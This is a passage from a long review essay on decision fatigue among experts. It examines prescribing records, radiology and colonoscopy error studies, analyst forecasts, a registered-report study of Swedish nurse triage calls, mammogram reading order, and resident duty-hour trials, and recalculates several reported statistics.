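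Linder's study is less open to this objection because it included only respiratory infections. The Israeli army study had the same restriction but found no rise. Its doctors rarely prescribed antibiotics for these infections at any hour, so perhaps prescribing was not their easy option. *Determinants of antibiotic prescriptions in a large cohort of children* found lower odds of a prescription for children seen on night shifts in an emergency department, when staff might be most tired. But the children who come at night may also differ from those who come during the day, so this finding is no better a test of fatigue than a daytime rise is.

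Time pressure may also explain part of the rise in prescribing over the day, since delays tend to build up. Neprash and Barnett compared appointments that started in the same hour and found that doctors prescribed opioids at 4.4% of those that started less than ten minutes late and 5.2% of those that started at least an hour late. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that shorter visits are also associated with more inappropriate antibiotic prescribing.

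At any given hour, a doctor who is far behind has often seen fewer patients than one who is on time. If the number of patients seen explained opioid prescribing, the late doctor should prescribe fewer opioids, not more. But the cases that caused the delay may also have been unusually tiring.

Neprash and Barnett also looked at other treatments for pain. Doctors prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs at about 14% of appointments and referred patients for physiotherapy at about 7%, regardless of the time of day or how far behind schedule they were. This makes it less likely that patients seen later needed more treatment of every kind. But the steady rate of physiotherapy referrals is also some evidence against the idea that tired doctors avoid any treatment that takes explaining.

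In interviews, clinicians describe both tiredness and time pressure. In *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*, most of the ten Scottish doctors and nurses noticed changes late in a shift, though two insisted that their decisions stayed the same. One nurse recalled thinking "you just want the antibiotics, whatever, here you go". Another became more cautious late in a shift because they worried about missing something, and one doctor tried harder when tired.

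Some of the 19 German doctors in *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue* said they became more impulsive when fatigued, while others said they put decisions off or left them to the next shift. Most thought fatigue affected their decisions less in emergencies, because they follow well-practised routines.

In *General practitioners’ perspectives on treatment decisions and interprofessional care for women* (Plate, Heinz and colleagues, 2026), 15 Swiss doctors discussed how they treat urinary infections. One said that with an allergic emergency and three patients with cuts waiting, there was no time to spend 10 or 20 minutes explaining why a patient might not need antibiotics. Others gave patients a backup prescription before a weekend, to use only if they didn't improve. In prescription records, this planning could look like an effect of end-of-week fatigue.

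The interviews make fatigue a believable cause, but they can't show how often it changes a decision. Clinicians may not notice gradual changes in their own standards, or may blame tiredness for decisions that had more to do with the patient.

### Which prescriptions were wrong

Even if fatigue changes decisions, most of these records can't show whether it makes them worse. Neprash and Barnett could not see how severe a patient's pain was, and the Australian data did not show whether a prescription was appropriate. Trinh and colleagues cite estimates that 10% to 50% of tests are unnecessary, so a doctor who orders fewer in the afternoon may be making better decisions. The screening study has a clearer standard because all its patients were due for a test, but a missing order might mean that the doctor forgot or that the patient refused.

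Antibiotic prescribing data can separate the two kinds of change described by signal detection theory. Patient Care Online reports another analysis by Linder's team, which compared the last hour of each session with the rest of it. In the last hour, prescribing rose from 76.4% to 78.8% for illnesses that can justify antibiotics and from 47.6% to 50.6% for illnesses that don't justify them.

If prescriptions in the first group count as hits and those in the second as false alarms, sensitivity (d′) is 0.78 both before and during the last hour, while the threshold (c) falls from −0.33 to −0.41. On these figures, the clinicians became slightly more willing to prescribe to patients in both groups, but no worse at telling them apart.

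This calculation assumes the recorded diagnoses are correct, but the clinicians who wrote the prescriptions also made the diagnoses. A doctor who has already decided to prescribe may record a borderline case as sinusitis instead of a cold, which makes the prescription look justified. If doctors do this more often when they are tired, some of their mistakes would not show up in the records.

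## Diagnoses and forecasts checked against what turned out to be true

In some jobs the right answer becomes known later, which lets researchers check whether tired experts make more mistakes. For example, a laboratory confirms that a growth was precancerous, a second reader spots a fracture the first one missed, or a company announces its profits.

### Radiologists before and after a day's work

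The radiology researcher Elizabeth Krupinski and her colleagues published one of the most direct tests in 2010. According to *Fatigue in radiology*, 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors still training in the specialty) looked for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays, once before and once after a day of ordinary clinical work. Half of the sets showed a fracture.

The readers' accuracy, measured as the area under the curve (AUC), fell from 0.885 to 0.852. AUC is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen case with a fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC doesn't depend on how much evidence a reader wants before reporting a fracture, the fall means that readers got worse at telling cases with fractures from cases without them, whether or not that threshold also moved.

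In the signal-detection model, d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By this formula, d′ fell from about 1.70 to 1.48, which would lower the accuracy of a reader with a neutral threshold from about 80% to 77%.

Harder cases can't explain the result, because the readers saw the same cases in the morning and in the evening. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports that the 30 easier cases came before the 30 harder ones. That order would bias a comparison between the start and end of a session, but not one between morning and evening.

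The loss of accuracy may have come partly from tired eyes. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that the readers had more trouble focusing after work. Eye tracking on some of the images showed that they also took longer to first look at a fracture and spent longer on the images overall, so they don't seem to have been rushing. The researchers did not test whether the readers who felt most tired lost the most accuracy. They also could not separate the effect of the day's work from the effects of the time of day or time awake.

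Krupinski's team found a similar drop with 44 other readers, who looked for lung nodules in CT scans. But *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that in the 1970s and 1980s, some studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays found worse detection at the end of the day and others found no change. In the bone study, residents' detection of fractures fell more than experienced radiologists' did, which fits the idea that expertise gives some protection.

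### Errors by hour and by workload

Hospital records cover far more scans, but under less controlled conditions. Hanna and colleagues studied 2,922,377 examinations. According to the 2025 review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors came an average of 8.97 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. The average is evidence that errors become more likely later in a shift only if correct readings came earlier on average. The peak is stronger evidence, but only long shifts reach the eleventh hour, and the radiologists who work them may read different kinds of scans.

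The same review gives rates of major discrepancies, which are serious disagreements between a first report and a later check. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT, the rate was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight, a difference of one scan in 10,000. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, it was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The odds of a major discrepancy on these scans were about 1.5 times as high overnight as by day, but that is only eight more per 10,000 scans. Patients who need an urgent MRI overnight may also be harder to diagnose than those with daytime appointments.

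Other hospitals have found no rise in errors at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a 2025 study of emergency reports, found that senior doctors corrected slightly fewer night reports than day reports, though the difference could be due to chance. Staff wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. The hospital also limits shifts to 12 hours and gives doctors 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Fatigue could still be a risk that a lighter workload and enough sleep can offset.

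Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, checked 1,006 X-rays and found no clear difference in errors between shifts (p = 0.57). For arms and legs, the doctors caught 86% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 92% of normal ones. A *Correction* from December 2024 keeps the overall result, but reports that residents made more errors at night and that 18% of missed diagnoses fell between 3 and 5 p.m., which it links to fatigue. The 18% figure doesn't show that the doctors did worse in those two hours, because the hospital may also have taken 18% of its X-rays then.

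Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, studied workload rather than time of day. They examined 643 errors that an American hospital had identified between 2014 and 2020 in brain and spine scans read by 16 specialists. The specialists made 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with 19 scans or fewer, and 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90. The second rate is 2.26 times the first, an increase of 126%, although the paper describes it as "226% higher".

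The contrast probably overstates the real difference. Ivanovic and colleagues tried every way of dividing the shifts within a chosen grid and kept the divisions that gave the strongest statistical results, which tends to exaggerate differences. The two rates above also come from separate divisions of the data. However, they suspect that busy shifts contain more simple scans. If so, the records understate the effect of workload.

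A high daily scan total doesn't show that a radiologist was tired when the error happened, because a mistake on the first scan of a 70-scan day still counts as a busy-day mistake. Shifts also ranged from 6 to 12 hours, so the same number of scans could mean very different paces. Because the analysis doesn't separate missed findings from false ones, it can't show whether radiologists' sensitivity or their threshold for reporting a finding changed.

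Ivanovic's group also compared errors with correct readings of the same type of scan by the same radiologist. Imaging Technology News (2023) gives odds ratios for error of 1.27 for a higher shift volume, 1.18 for a longer reading time and 1.69 for weekend work. The differences in workload were modest. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* gives averages of about 50 scans per shift for errors and about 45 for correct readings.

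The radiologists spent longer on the scans they got wrong, 16.3 minutes on average compared with 14.8. This is evidence against haste alone as the cause and suggests that many of these scans were hard. But the researchers measured reading time from when the previous report was completed, so it includes phone calls and other interruptions, which could also lead to errors.

### Colonoscopies by hour and by day

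In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A laboratory identifies these from the tissue the doctor removes. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. It can therefore fall in the afternoon because doctors look less carefully or because fewer of the patients have adenomas. Doctors don't re-examine the bowel after most clear results, so they don't know how many adenomas they missed.

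Studies of whether the time of day affects what doctors find during colonoscopies contradict each other. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* cites two studies in which doctors found more growths in the morning, and one of over 100,000 screenings in which afternoon examinations were 1.14 times as likely to find advanced growths. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* found no decline in detection, even in evening sessions.

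Working patterns might explain some of the disagreement. The evening-session study cites earlier research that found no decline when doctors worked in half-day blocks. If detection falls in the afternoon only among doctors who also worked all morning, the cause is more likely to be accumulated work than the time of day. A flat afternoon rate in a clinic that brings in fresh doctors at lunchtime would then be consistent with fatigue. But clinics that use half-day blocks may differ in other ways, such as how many patients they book.

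Evidence from a similar examination of the stomach is also ambiguous. In *Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Outcomes Variated by the Time of the Day*, which covers 14,597 examinations, doctors found fewer lesions and took fewer tissue samples as the day went on. They may have missed more lesions, they may have wanted stronger grounds before taking a sample, or the patients examined later may have differed.

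In 2023, *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* compared examinations with and without software that helps doctors find polyps. Without it, doctors found adenomas in 13.7% of patients early in a half-day session and 5.7% late in one, a large effect (odds ratio 2.4, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.5; d of about 0.5). With it, the rates were 23.0% and 22.1%. The time-of-day effects with and without the software differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

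This is good evidence that the software removed the decline in that setting, but it doesn't show that tiredness caused the decline, because software that draws attention to polyps could also help a doctor who is hurried or careless. The unassisted doctors also found few adenomas even when fresh, so the software had a lot of room to improve detection.

*The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, a smaller 2023 study, found that computer assistance raised adenoma detection in both the morning and the afternoon, but not by a statistically significant amount. It included only two doctors, so it could neither confirm nor contradict the larger study's result.

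*Is there a "weekend effect" in adenoma detection rate?* (2026) suggests that the pace of work matters too. It groups 16,550 examinations by withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. The shares and totals in the table are calculated from its counts.

| Withdrawal time | Share of weekday examinations | Weekday detection | Share of weekend examinations | Weekend detection |
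|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.27 minutes | 20% | 6.7% | 40% | 7.8% |
| Up to 4.32 minutes | 24% | 14.1% | 26% | 22.2% |
| Up to 5.87 minutes | 27% | 27.6% | 20% | 37.7% |
| Longer | 29% | 48.1% | 14% | 55.1% |
| All | 100% | 26.2% | 100% | 24.1% |

Doctors found adenomas at a slightly lower rate at weekends overall, but at least as often when examinations of similar length were compared. The overall rate was lower because the share of examinations in the quickest group was twice as large at weekends. It looks as though the doctors hurried at weekends but found no less in the time they took. However, finding and removing a polyp can itself lengthen an examination, so the longest examinations may partly be long because the doctor found something.

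### Tired doctors' notes and heart-attack tests

All these studies use the hour or the workload as a stand-in for tiredness. In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) tried to detect tiredness itself from the notes that 60 emergency doctors wrote for 129,228 patient visits to one American hospital between 2010 and 2012.

The researchers started with notes from doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days, counting the current shift, and notes from doctors on their first shift in a week. The patients in the two groups seemed similar. Their age, sex and race did not differ clearly, and only 10 of 154 reasons for the visit did, about as many as chance would produce.

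Next, they described each note by its length, its readability, the kinds of words in it and how predictable it was. They measured predictability with GPT-2, an early language model, which estimated how likely each word was given the words before it. They then fitted a logistic regression on these features to predict which group a note came from.

On 11,772 notes not used to fit it, the model reached an AUC of 0.60. Given one note from each group, it would identify the busy doctor's note about 60% of the time. Busy doctors wrote more predictable notes, with fewer words such as "think" and "believe" and more such as "clear" and "never", though each difference was slight.

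Hsu and colleagues assumed that true tiredness depends on the week's workload and other influences, such as a bad night's sleep, and that both affect notes in the same way. If so, a tired-looking note from a doctor with a rested-looking schedule might mean the doctor had slept badly, and the model's score would measure tiredness better than the schedule does. They therefore did not want the model's guesses to match the schedule perfectly. In support of this, the score was higher for notes from overnight shifts, for doctors with irregular starting times and for patients seen later in a shift, although the model had not been trained on any of these factors.

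Finally, the 2023 analysis compared the score with the yield of heart-attack testing, the share of tested patients who turn out to have the condition. Among 1,017 tested patients, the number of days a doctor had worked made no clear difference to the yield. But each increase of one standard deviation in the note's score went with a yield about 18% lower. The published version, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), reports 19%. The 2023 estimate was only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be much smaller.

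A lower yield could mean that doctors became worse at distinguishing patients who were having heart attacks from those who weren't, or that they became more willing to test. Suppose one patient in ten has a heart attack, and a rested doctor has a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold. Yield falls by 19% if d′ drops to about 1.64, and by the same amount if d′ stays at 2 but the doctor becomes more willing to test (c = −0.27). In the second case, the doctor would catch more heart attacks but also order more unnecessary tests. To tell which change had occurred, researchers would need to know which untested patients had heart attacks.

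Another problem is that the score can depend on the patient as well as the doctor, because the note describes the patient. Someone with vague, mild chest pain may get both a predictable note and a negative test, however alert the doctor is. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex, race and main complaint, but two people with chest pain can still differ a great deal. They checked that patients were alike across doctors with heavy and light workloads, but not across notes with high and low scores.

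Two of the study's other results clearly show that the score responds to things other than fatigue. Notes about Black and Hispanic patients scored higher than notes about white patients, even though doctors' workloads did not vary with patients' race. The gap was larger than the one between night and day shifts. Doctors may engage less with some patients, which would matter in its own right but is different from fatigue. Histories written by a language model, which can't be tired, scored 74% higher than doctors' own.

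### Earnings forecasts issued one after another

Financial analysts estimate how much profit per share a company will report, and the company later publishes the true figure. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) used 386,924 such forecasts from 2002 to 2015 to see whether analysts' forecasts get worse as they make more of them in a day.

Some companies are easier to predict than others, so they scored each forecast against those of other analysts covering the same company at about the same time:

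relative accuracy = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of their errors

A positive score means the analyst did better than the median. The table shows averages by the forecast's place in the analyst's day. A new forecast counts as "herding" if it lies between the analyst's previous one and the consensus, and a forecast counts as rounded if it ends in 0 or 5 cents.

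| Place in the day | Relative accuracy | Herding | Previous forecast reissued | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 28% | 57% | 30% |
| Second | 0.39 | 30% | 64% | 30% |
| Third | 0.24 | 32% | 74% | 30% |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 35% | 82% | 31% |
| Fifth or later | 0.11 | 38% | 90% | 28% |

Much of the fall in accuracy reflects differences between analysts and between days. Analysts issued only one forecast on 86% of the days in the sample. When Hirshleifer and colleagues compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, accuracy fell by an estimated 0.11 standard deviations or so from the first forecast to the fifth, compared with 0.37 in the raw averages. Analysts still herded and reissued old forecasts more often as the day went on. Rounding rose only slightly among forecasts between $1 and $10, and only after adjustment, and the rise was no longer significant in a stricter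 comparison.

A forecast is a number, so it has no yes-or-no threshold, but lower accuracy roughly corresponds to lower sensitivity, and reissuing an old forecast to a default decision. Analysts became less accurate and also reissued more old forecasts, as rational inattention theory would predict if they found it harder and harder to take in information. Hirshleifer and colleagues controlled for the time of day and found the same pattern in both morning and afternoon forecasts. More experienced analysts declined just as much, so expertise didn't seem to protect them.

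The companies that analysts covered early in the day tended to be smaller, with fewer other analysts following them and more spending on research. These traits make profits harder to predict, so the later forecasts were not the harder ones. But analysts choose the order themselves. They might start with companies they have learned something new about and then reissue their old forecasts for the rest, which would make later forecasts less accurate and more often reissued even if the analysts weren't tired.

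Hirshleifer and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule this out. When they excluded forecasts made just after a company announced its earnings, the results hardly changed. This makes public news an unlikely explanation, but an analyst's own research could still have determined the order of the forecasts.

Jiao (2022), in *Managing Decision Fatigue*, found the same fall in accuracy in forecasts made between 2002 and 2019. The published version covers 605,835 forecasts, according to Choudhury and Saravanan. Jiao also found that analysts put the companies most important to their careers earlier in the day, especially if those companies were hard to predict. Analysts who did this more were more likely to move to a prestigious firm.

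Jiao takes this as a sign that analysts know they tire and plan around it. But it also gives them a reason to put more work into the early forecasts, which would make those forecasts more accurate even if nobody tired. Hirshleifer and colleagues still found the fall in accuracy when they compared an analyst's forecasts for the same company within the same year, so a lasting preference for important companies can't explain all of it. Day-to-day changes in how much a company matters still could.

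## Tests in which tiredness was assigned by chance

Andersson and colleagues used overlapping shifts on Sweden's 1177 nurse advice line as a natural experiment. Nurses there take whichever call comes next, unlike financial analysts, who can choose which forecast to make first. When shifts overlap in the afternoon, chance therefore decides whether a caller reaches a tired nurse or a fresh one. The same nurses rotate between morning and afternoon shifts, so the two groups are unlikely to differ in skill or habits.

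### A plan fixed before the data arrived

Their study was a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have seen the data and agrees in principle to publish the results however they turn out. This matters for decision fatigue because researchers can look for it in many ways. A researcher who can choose the hour, the place in the queue or the time since a break as the measure of tiredness, and can count either a rise or a fall in ratings as fatigue, will usually find something that looks like fatigue.

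Andersson and colleagues first explored 203,100 decisions from the autumns of 2019 and 2020, and found the same misleading rise in urgency through the day as in their later records. They add in their supplement that a call's place in a nurse's queue has the same problem, because calls late in a shift also tend to come late in the day. When they compared tired and fresh nurses who were taking calls at the same time, the pattern disappeared.

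They then wrote a plan for testing new calls from the autumns of 2021 and 2022, which they could not obtain until the journal had accepted the plan in May 2024. One of the reviewers was Julia Allan, a psychologist who had reported decision fatigue among Scottish telephone nurses. According to Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, the first draft predicted that tired nurses would use both the highest and the lowest ratings more, and also that they would move towards their own usual rating. Allan objected that these could not normally both be true. The team dropped the first of these, and demoted its predictions about call length and consultations with colleagues to exploratory questions. Two main predictions remained:

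- Tired nurses more often give a caller their own usual rating for that type of complaint, as rational inattention theory implies.
- Tired nurses give higher urgency ratings on average, because "urgent" is their likely default.

A nurse's usual rating was the one she gave most often to other calls of the same type, such as chest pain, provided she had taken at least eight of them.

The new data contained 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used only about 6% of the calls. The overlap test used 9,648 calls from the afternoon hours when the two shifts overlapped. It compared calls taken by morning nurses near the end of their shift with calls taken by afternoon nurses near the start of theirs. The other test used 4,940 calls from busy runs and compared calls before a break of 8 to 40 minutes with calls after it.

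### How strong the evidence for no effect is

The team reported its results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times as likely the data are under one hypothesis as under another. A factor of 22 in favour of no effect means the data are 22 times as likely if tiredness makes no difference as if it has the predicted effect. The team had decided in advance to treat a factor of 10 as conclusive.

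The last column of the table is a recalculation from the published estimates, explained below.

| Comparison | Prediction | Estimate (95% credible interval) | Published Bayes factor for no effect | With a narrower prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | More usual ratings | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 | 2.4 |
| End of shift against start | Higher urgency | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 | 0.7 |
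| Before a break against after | More usual ratings | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 | 11 |
| Before a break against after | Higher urgency | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 | 15 |

All four published factors are 22 or more, but their size depends on the prior, which is the spread of effect sizes that the researchers treat as possible beforehand. The calculation needs a prior because the hypothesis that tiredness has an effect doesn't specify how large the effect is. Andersson and colleagues report using a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. On the urgency scale that means 10 steps, but the highest and lowest ratings are only four steps apart, so about two-thirds of the effects that this prior allows are impossible. A prior this wide gives little probability to any particular small effect, so almost any small estimate will count as strong evidence for no effect.

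A standard approximation shows how much this matters:

Bayes factor for an effect = s/√(s² + τ²) × exp[z²τ² / 2(s² + τ²)]

Here s is the standard error of the estimate, z is the estimate divided by s, and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. For a prediction with a direction, the result is then multiplied by twice the probability that the effect has the predicted sign. In the overlap test, morning nurses rated calls 0.071 steps more urgent, with a standard error of 0.038. With τ = 10, the formula gives about 24 to 1 for no effect, close to the published 22. With τ = 0.28 steps, which matches the effect the team was looking for, it gives about 1.4 to 1 in favour of fatigue, so the data hardly favour either side. (The published factors for the break test fit a τ of 1 better than the stated 10.)

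The credible intervals depend much less on the prior and are a better guide. A 95% credible interval is the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true effect, given the data and the prior. The team's target effect was a d of 0.20 or an odds ratio of 1.5, which is half the fall in surgery bookings at the Swedish orthopaedic clinic. All four intervals exclude it. They also exclude effects as large as those in the American antibiotic and opioid records, though effect sizes from such different jobs can only be compared roughly. They do not exclude a small rise in urgency by the end of a shift, up to a d of about 0.10.

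The study had ample power to find the target effect. Before getting the data, the team simulated 10,000 samples with a true d of 0.20, and 99.9% of them gave a Bayes factor above 10 in favor of a fatigue effect. It also simulated 10,000 samples with no effect, and 84% of those gave a Bayes factor above 10 in favor of no effect. The team then received fewer calls than the 270,000 it expected, probably because the pilot period included a busy stretch of the pandemic. This did not change the power of the overlap test, but it reduced the chance of conclusive evidence for a true effect in the break test to about 90%.

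A more serious limit is that the team compared urgency ratings without knowing which were right. If tired nurses sent more of the wrong callers to emergency care and fewer of the right ones, the average rating might not change, and the test of usual ratings would detect the mistakes only if they moved ratings closer to those the nurse usually gave. The nurses also used software that guides their questions for each symptom, which may protect them from lapses. The team did not measure how tired the nurses were.

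The exploratory results on call length conflicted. Morning nurses' calls were about 15 seconds shorter than those of the fresh afternoon nurses, while calls just before a break were about 16 seconds longer than calls just after one.

### Scottish nurses and their breaks

Allan's own study had suggested the opposite. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on NHS 24, Scotland's medical helpline. It measured how often a nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional the same day, which is the safest choice for the patient but uses the most resources.

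The odds of such a referral rose by 5.5% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%) with each call since the nurse's last break. They rose by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next, an effect size of about d = 0.22. Neither the number of hours nor the number of calls since the start of the shift made a clear difference.

The Scottish results therefore agree with the Swedish overlap test, which compared nurses by time since the start of the shift, and the two studies conflict only over breaks. If a break clears whatever builds up, a nurse who is six hours into a shift but has just had coffee should decide much like one who has just arrived.

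Part of that conflict may come from how the Swedish test counted calls. If a nurse takes seven calls between breaks, the last five before a break come, on average, only two calls later than the first five after the previous break. At the Scottish rate, two calls would raise the odds by about 11% (d = 0.06), an effect the Swedish test had little power to detect. Andersson and colleagues also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so some of their "breaks" may have been paperwork. Allan had raised this problem as a reviewer and persuaded them to lower the longest gap they counted as a break from 60 minutes to 40.

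Even so, the Swedish estimate is in the opposite direction to the predicted effect, and its upper limit is a d of 0.02. The Scottish study has a weakness, because nurses' breaks were not randomly timed. If nurses tend to put off a break until a run of serious calls is over, the calls before breaks will be more serious than the calls after them, and referrals will rise before breaks even if nobody is tired. The Swedish break test has the same weakness, so the overlap test deserves more weight than either.

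Allan wrote in her final review for Communications Psychology that the Swedish result made "a persuasive case" that decision fatigue may not explain the changes in health workers' decisions over a day. But she doubted that changes in the mix of cases could explain every earlier finding. She gave the example of hospital staff who wash their hands less as a shift goes on, even though the decision is nearly identical each time.

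### Mammograms read in reverse

Breast screening decisions, unlike those in the nurses' records, can be checked against a right answer. In England two specialists independently read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If both read a batch in the same order and their attention fades, they will be least attentive for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether it helps to have one reader go through the batch in reverse.

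The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly chose whether the batch's two readers would see the cases in the same order or in opposite orders. The median batch covered 35 women.

| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
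| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The remedy didn't work. Based on earlier records, the researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, but the confidence interval excludes an increase that large. The result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

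This comparison alone can't rule out that readers tire. Suppose each reader catches 85% of cancers in the first half of a batch and only 75% in the second half, and that their misses are independent. If they read in the same order, both miss 2.25% of the cancers in the first half (0.15 × 0.15) and 6.25% in the second (0.25 × 0.25), an average of 4.25%. If they read in opposite orders, both miss 3.75% throughout (0.15 × 0.25). So even if each reader's detection rate fell by ten percentage points, the reversed group would have found fewer than 30 extra cancers out of more than 5,000, while chance alone would often produce a difference of 100.

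A better test is to follow each reader through the batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did this in an unplanned analysis. The odds that the first reader detected a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first woman (odds ratio 0.995 after adjustment, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06). The odds of recall fell by about 11%. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and Mackworth's volunteers had begun to miss signals within roughly that time.

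Many readers examine several batches without a break, so the team went back to the data to study longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted how many women's mammograms a reader had examined since last pausing for at least 20 minutes. They also added cancers found within three years of a clear result, which let them estimate how many the readers had missed.

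| Women read since the last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer women, and nearly all of the drop in recalls was in false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled. The researchers found no clear change in the share of cancers detected or in d′, a measure of sensitivity. They conclude that the readers' threshold for recall rose while their sensitivity stayed the same, and they recommend letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose.

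The fall in recalls is convincing because the trial reversed the order of half the batches for one of the readers. Recalls fell as readers worked through a batch, whichever order it was in, so the fall can't be explained by riskier women coming first. It also appeared among sessions of similar length, so it probably wasn't caused by long sessions belonging to quick readers who recall few women.

The claim that detection did not decline is less secure. The estimated odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 100 women, that is 4% lower odds of detection. Over 200 women, it is 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher.

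If readers become less willing to recall women as a session goes on, they should also miss only slightly more cancers. In the first session of the working day, readers correctly cleared 95.3% of healthy women in the first 30 cases and 96.5% after the 90th. Under the equal-variance model of signal detection, a reader who began by catching 80% of cancers would catch about 76% after that shift. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that the real loss is smaller because English readers recall women on slight evidence, so the women they stop recalling rarely have cancer.

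Researchers in Norway followed 148 radiologists reading the mammograms of 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases, the number of cancers found fell by 5% and false recalls fell by 19%. The English team describes its result as partly conflicting with this. The two results may be similar, since the English estimate was 4%, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The recall rate started at about 5% after at least eight hours away from reading, and at about 4.7% after a shorter break. The shorter break partly returned readers to their more cautious standard and brought back some false alarms, but breaks did not restore accuracy in the way a fatigue theory would predict. Whether the return to caution is good depends on how many more cancers the readers detect as a result.

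The readers set their own pace and breaks and could look at each mammogram for as long as they wanted, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had one second per step. This difference may explain why decades of laboratory work on vigilance predicted a larger loss than the screening records show. It also limits how far the result applies to experts who can't control their pace.

### Shorter shifts for trainee doctors

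A night and a day on a hospital ward is much more tiring than a stretch of calls or mammograms. American medical residents have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more, and several trials have randomly assigned hospitals or training programmes to keep such shifts or limit them. These trials test the effects of sleep loss as much as those of long runs of decisions, but they should at least show whether making doctors less tired prevents mistakes.

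In 2011 the body that accredits American residencies limited first-year residents to 16 hours at a stretch. Two large trials then compared that rule with more flexible schedules. The FIRST trial, summarised in PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017), randomised 118 surgical training programmes. The iCOMPARE trial randomised 63 internal medicine programmes. Its protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, defines the main outcome as the change in deaths within 30 days among older patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme.

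Neither trial found that the limit saved lives, and FIRST found no difference in serious surgical complications. After FIRST, the accrediting body again allowed first-year residents to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours.

This does not prove that tired doctors are safe. First-year surgical residents spend only a minority of their time in the operating theatre, so their tiredness may have little effect on how operations turn out. Deaths are also an insensitive measure, since most mistakes don't kill anyone and senior staff catch many of them. A rule about shifts also may not change how tired people are. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) describes a randomised comparison by Mathias Basner and colleagues, part of iCOMPARE, in which residents on the two kinds of schedule did not differ in chronic sleep loss, sleepiness or alertness.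 If residents on the flexible schedule were no more tired than the others, their patients' survival can't show how tiredness affects care.

The third trial, ROSTERS, measured both sleep and mistakes. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) studied six American intensive-care units for children. Each unit spent eight months on its old schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on a new one, with shifts of at most 16 hours, in an order assigned at random. Doctors followed the residents round the clock and noted suspected errors, nurses searched the patients' charts, and reviewers who didn't know the schedule judged which errors were serious.

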